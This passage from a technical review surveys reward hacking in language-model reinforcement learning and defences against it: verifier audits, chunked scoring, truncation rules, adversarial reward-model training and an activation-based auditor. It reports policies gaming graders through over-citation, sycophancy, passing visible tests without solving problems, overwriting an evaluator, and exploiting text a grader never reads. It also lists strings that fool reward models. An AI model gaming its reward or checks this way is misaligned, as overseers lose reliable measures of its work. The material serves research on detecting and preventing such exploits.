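Wan and colleagues also warn that a verifier's measured error rate applies only to the kind of attempts it was measured on. Training pushes the policy towards attempts the verifier scores too highly, so a threshold chosen before training may stop working. A team therefore has to label new samples during the run.

A panel can share the training grader's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges carry only about two independent votes' worth of information. In another study they cite, a policy trained against reasoning judges also fooled the stronger judge that the researchers used as ground truth. Graders can also lose independence simply by sharing code. If both receive their input through the same truncation function, neither gets the end of the response, so their agreement is no evidence about the quality of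 that part.

### Seven degraded verifiers and an exact one

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids relying on a second, imperfect grader by using a task that a program can grade exactly. A set of access rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. The policy model has to explain the decision by citing the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can find, for each decision, every smallest set of features that determines it.

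The exact reward combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) and recall (the share of a smallest sufficient set that the policy cites), then subtracts penalties for excess length and for stating the wrong decision. The researchers made seven degraded versions of the verifier that computes this reward, trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against each for 150 steps, and scored every response with the exact verifier in parallel.

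Before training, they tested each degraded verifier on pairs of prepared explanations. A verifier's selection error is the share of pairs in which it preferred the worse explanation, with each tie counted as half an error. The table shows five of these verifiers. The policy scored 0.731 before training. Where the table lists two final scores, they come from two runs.

| Training verifier | Selection error | Final exact score | Steps without a training signal |
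|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.504 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Checks whether the cited features are sufficient | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Checks recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |
| Can't tell certain related features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |

Under the sufficiency check, citing an extra feature never lowers the score and may complete a sufficient set, so the policy learned to cite nearly everything. The average number of features cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. On new rules, the policy from the first run scored 0.940 with the sufficiency check and 0.667 with the exact verifier.

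When the verifier checked only the decision, nearly every response earned full reward, so most training steps changed nothing. The verifier that merged related features also had a blind spot, but it still ranked most explanations correctly and did little harm.

The other two versions did no clear harm either. The first used rules with an entry missing, and its policies finished at 0.875 and 0.840. The second had Claude Haiku identify the cited features. The researchers had expected the policy to exploit this judge because it scored early responses too highly. But its selection error on the training rules was only 0.090, and the policy reached 0.865.

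Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the results with a formula for the loss compared with exact training:

$$\text{loss} \approx \beta \times s \times u$$

Here $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of steps that produce a training signal. The constant $\beta$ is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers, which score explanations too highly on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With $s = 0.2$ and $u = 0.5$, the predicted loss is 0.18 for an optimistic verifier and 0.08 for a pessimistic one.

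They advise teams to prefer a pessimistic verifier if they must choose. But in the table, misreading features at random, which is a pessimistic error, left the policy below its starting score at a rate of 15%, about as badly off as the sufficiency check did. The optimistic verifiers did more damage per unit of selection error, but not always more in total.

In ten further runs with other software, settings and a second model, training on the sufficiency check always reduced accuracy, and in seven runs the loss exceeded two standard errors. But the losses were smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 compared with about 0.218 originally, and none of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the difference. The audit is therefore useful for ranking verifiers, but not yet for predicting how much accuracy a model will lose by training on one.

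### Scoring in overlapping pieces

When a response is too long for the grader, software can score it in pieces. *ChunkRank* (2026), a tool for answering questions about long documents, reserves part of the model's window for the prompt and output, then splits the text into pieces that fit in the rest. Neighbouring pieces overlap, so a sentence at a boundary appears whole in at least one piece if the overlap is long enough. With a 2,000-token window, a 400-token prompt and a 200-token overlap, a 3,000-token response splits into two pieces, containing tokens 1 to 1,600 and 1,401 to 3,000.

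The harder choice is how to combine the scores. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes adding them up, which gives longer responses more reward whenever the scores are positive. An average hides isolated errors. If nine pieces score 0.8 and one with a false figure scores 0.2, the average is 0.74, and the policy can dilute the error further by writing more. Taking the lowest score prevents this dilution but makes the result more sensitive to the grader's mistakes. If the grader wrongly gives 5% of sound pieces a low score and its errors are independent, a sound response of ten pieces has about a 40% chance of getting a low score overall.

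*Monocle* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used one judge to score each part of a generated research paper and a second to combine those scores into an overall one. On 92 papers, with GPT-4o-mini, the rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.228 for direct judging to 0.351. Adding human-scored examples raised it to 0.550, although similar examples did not help the direct judge. At least two people scored each paper, each spending about an hour on it.

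The final judge in Monocle receives the parts as well as their scores, so the input limit still partly constrains the method. A judge that receives only one piece at a time can't detect that page 2 contradicts page 20. Similarly, participants in a user study for *Evalet* (2025) who assessed outputs through fragments tended to lose sight of structure and coherence. The researchers tested Monocle on finished papers and did not train a policy against its scores.

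### No reward for unread text

A stricter remedy is to withhold reward from any response that the grader did not receive in full. The safest is to lower the policy's generation limit so that responses fit. If the grader has room for 1,600 response tokens and its tokenizer produces 20% more tokens than the policy's, the policy should generate at most 1,333 tokens.

If longer responses are necessary, the software can give any response that exceeds the input limit the same reward as a failed one. This removes the benefit of placing an error past the cutoff, but it also penalizes good long answers, especially in languages that need more tokens. Masking these responses instead has the same trade-offs as masking at the generation limit.

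Software could also exclude only the unread tokens from the update. This would remove the noise those tokens add, but the policy could still raise its reward by moving a flaw past the cutoff. No published experiment seems to have compared these rules, and none of them helps when the grader receives the whole response but scores it wrongly.

### Training reward models on their failures

Adversarial training searches for responses that a reward model wrongly scores highly and adds them to its training data as bad examples. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, call their version Adv-RM. It trains an attacking policy with the reward

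$$R_{\text{adv}} = R_1 - \lambda R_2$$

where $R_1$ is the score from the target reward model and $R_2$ the score from another. The formula applies only when $R_1$ exceeds the average score of ordinary responses to the prompt, and otherwise the attacker gets a much lower reward. The attacker therefore looks for text that the target likes and the other model strongly dislikes.

The attack targeted three leading reward models, and human judges confirmed that it worked on 79% to 100% of the tested prompts, depending on the model. One model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long text with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

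To repair the blind spots, the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 8 billion parameters. They paired about 1,000 attacks with better ordinary responses and retrained the reward model from scratch, then repeated the search once. Policies trained against the retrained model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against ordinary reward models. In a test that used a stronger reward model in place of human judgment, the best score rose only slightly, so the main benefit was stability. The full process took 672 GPU hours instead of 224.

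This attack stopped working after two rounds, but a different search might still succeed. The method also misses any response that both reward models overrate. More data did not solve this, and adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the trained policies worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar. Hardening a judge against strings that fool it uses the same idea and has a similar limitation.

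### An auditor inside the reward model

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model unchanged and train a second network, the auditor, to recognise exploits. An attacking policy tries to score highly without alerting the auditor, which learns from the attacks. The auditor works on the reward model's internal activations, which can contain information that the final score leaves out. During ordinary training, its estimate $A$ that a response is genuine reduces the reward:

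$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \times A^{\gamma}$$

The auditor gave genuine responses an average score of 0.89 and exploits 0.21, though both had high rewards. With $\gamma = 2$, a response scored 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one scored 0.21 keeps 4%.

The table compares several methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and test gaming means writing code that passes visible tests without solving the problem.

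| Training | Sycophancy | Response length | Test gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 tokens | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 tokens | 56.9% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 tokens | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the attacks | 43.1% | 184 tokens | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 tokens | 18.4% |

The auditor did better than retraining the reward model on the same attacks. With the auditor, the policy solved slightly more programming problems than with the ordinary reward model. Beigi and colleagues report that the auditor misclassified between 4% and 9% of responses. It transferred poorly between programming and the other two tasks, with detection only slightly better than chance. The method also needs access to the reward model's activations, so it won't work with a judge available only through an outside service.

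The formula works only when rewards are positive. If a response scores −4 and the auditor gives it 0.2, the gated reward is −0.16, so looking like an exploit would raise the response's reward. Reward models often produce negative scores, so a team would have to shift them above zero before applying the formula.

The auditor takes its input from the reward model's activations, so it cannot distinguish two responses that are identical after truncation. The experiments tested bad standards, such as rewarding flattery, but not missing text. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that uses the policy's activations instead, which could in principle contain signs of an exploit that are missing from the grader's input. It cut one policy's rate of overwriting its evaluator from 99.9% to 24.9%, but researchers have tested it on only one exploit.

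### What to report

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. To make results easier to compare, they recommend that studies report the following.

| Topic | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Name, version, extraction settings and coverage; the unit it judges and its output limit; the separate grader used for evaluation |
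| Verifier errors | False-positive and false-negative rates, or $J$ with an interval, on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training; whether errors are random or systematic; results of adversarial probes; share of invalid verdicts |
| Training | An oracle reward beside the training reward; the best and final checkpoints; success within one attempt and within several; variation between runs |
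| Evaluation | More than one model family; comparison runs with random rewards and format-only rewards; benchmarks newer than the model; results by problem and category |
| Rewards without reference answers | Accuracy of the rewards themselves, as well as of the labels the model generates |
| Data | Checks of the reference answers; removal of examples that contain reward hacking; published verdicts and code |

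They also advise against treating varied output as a sign of healthy training.

The list omits the grader's input limit, its tokenizer and the share of responses that software truncated before scoring. A study could follow every item and still not show whether the grader received the end of each response. Reporting all three, with the share broken down by language, would take a few lines.
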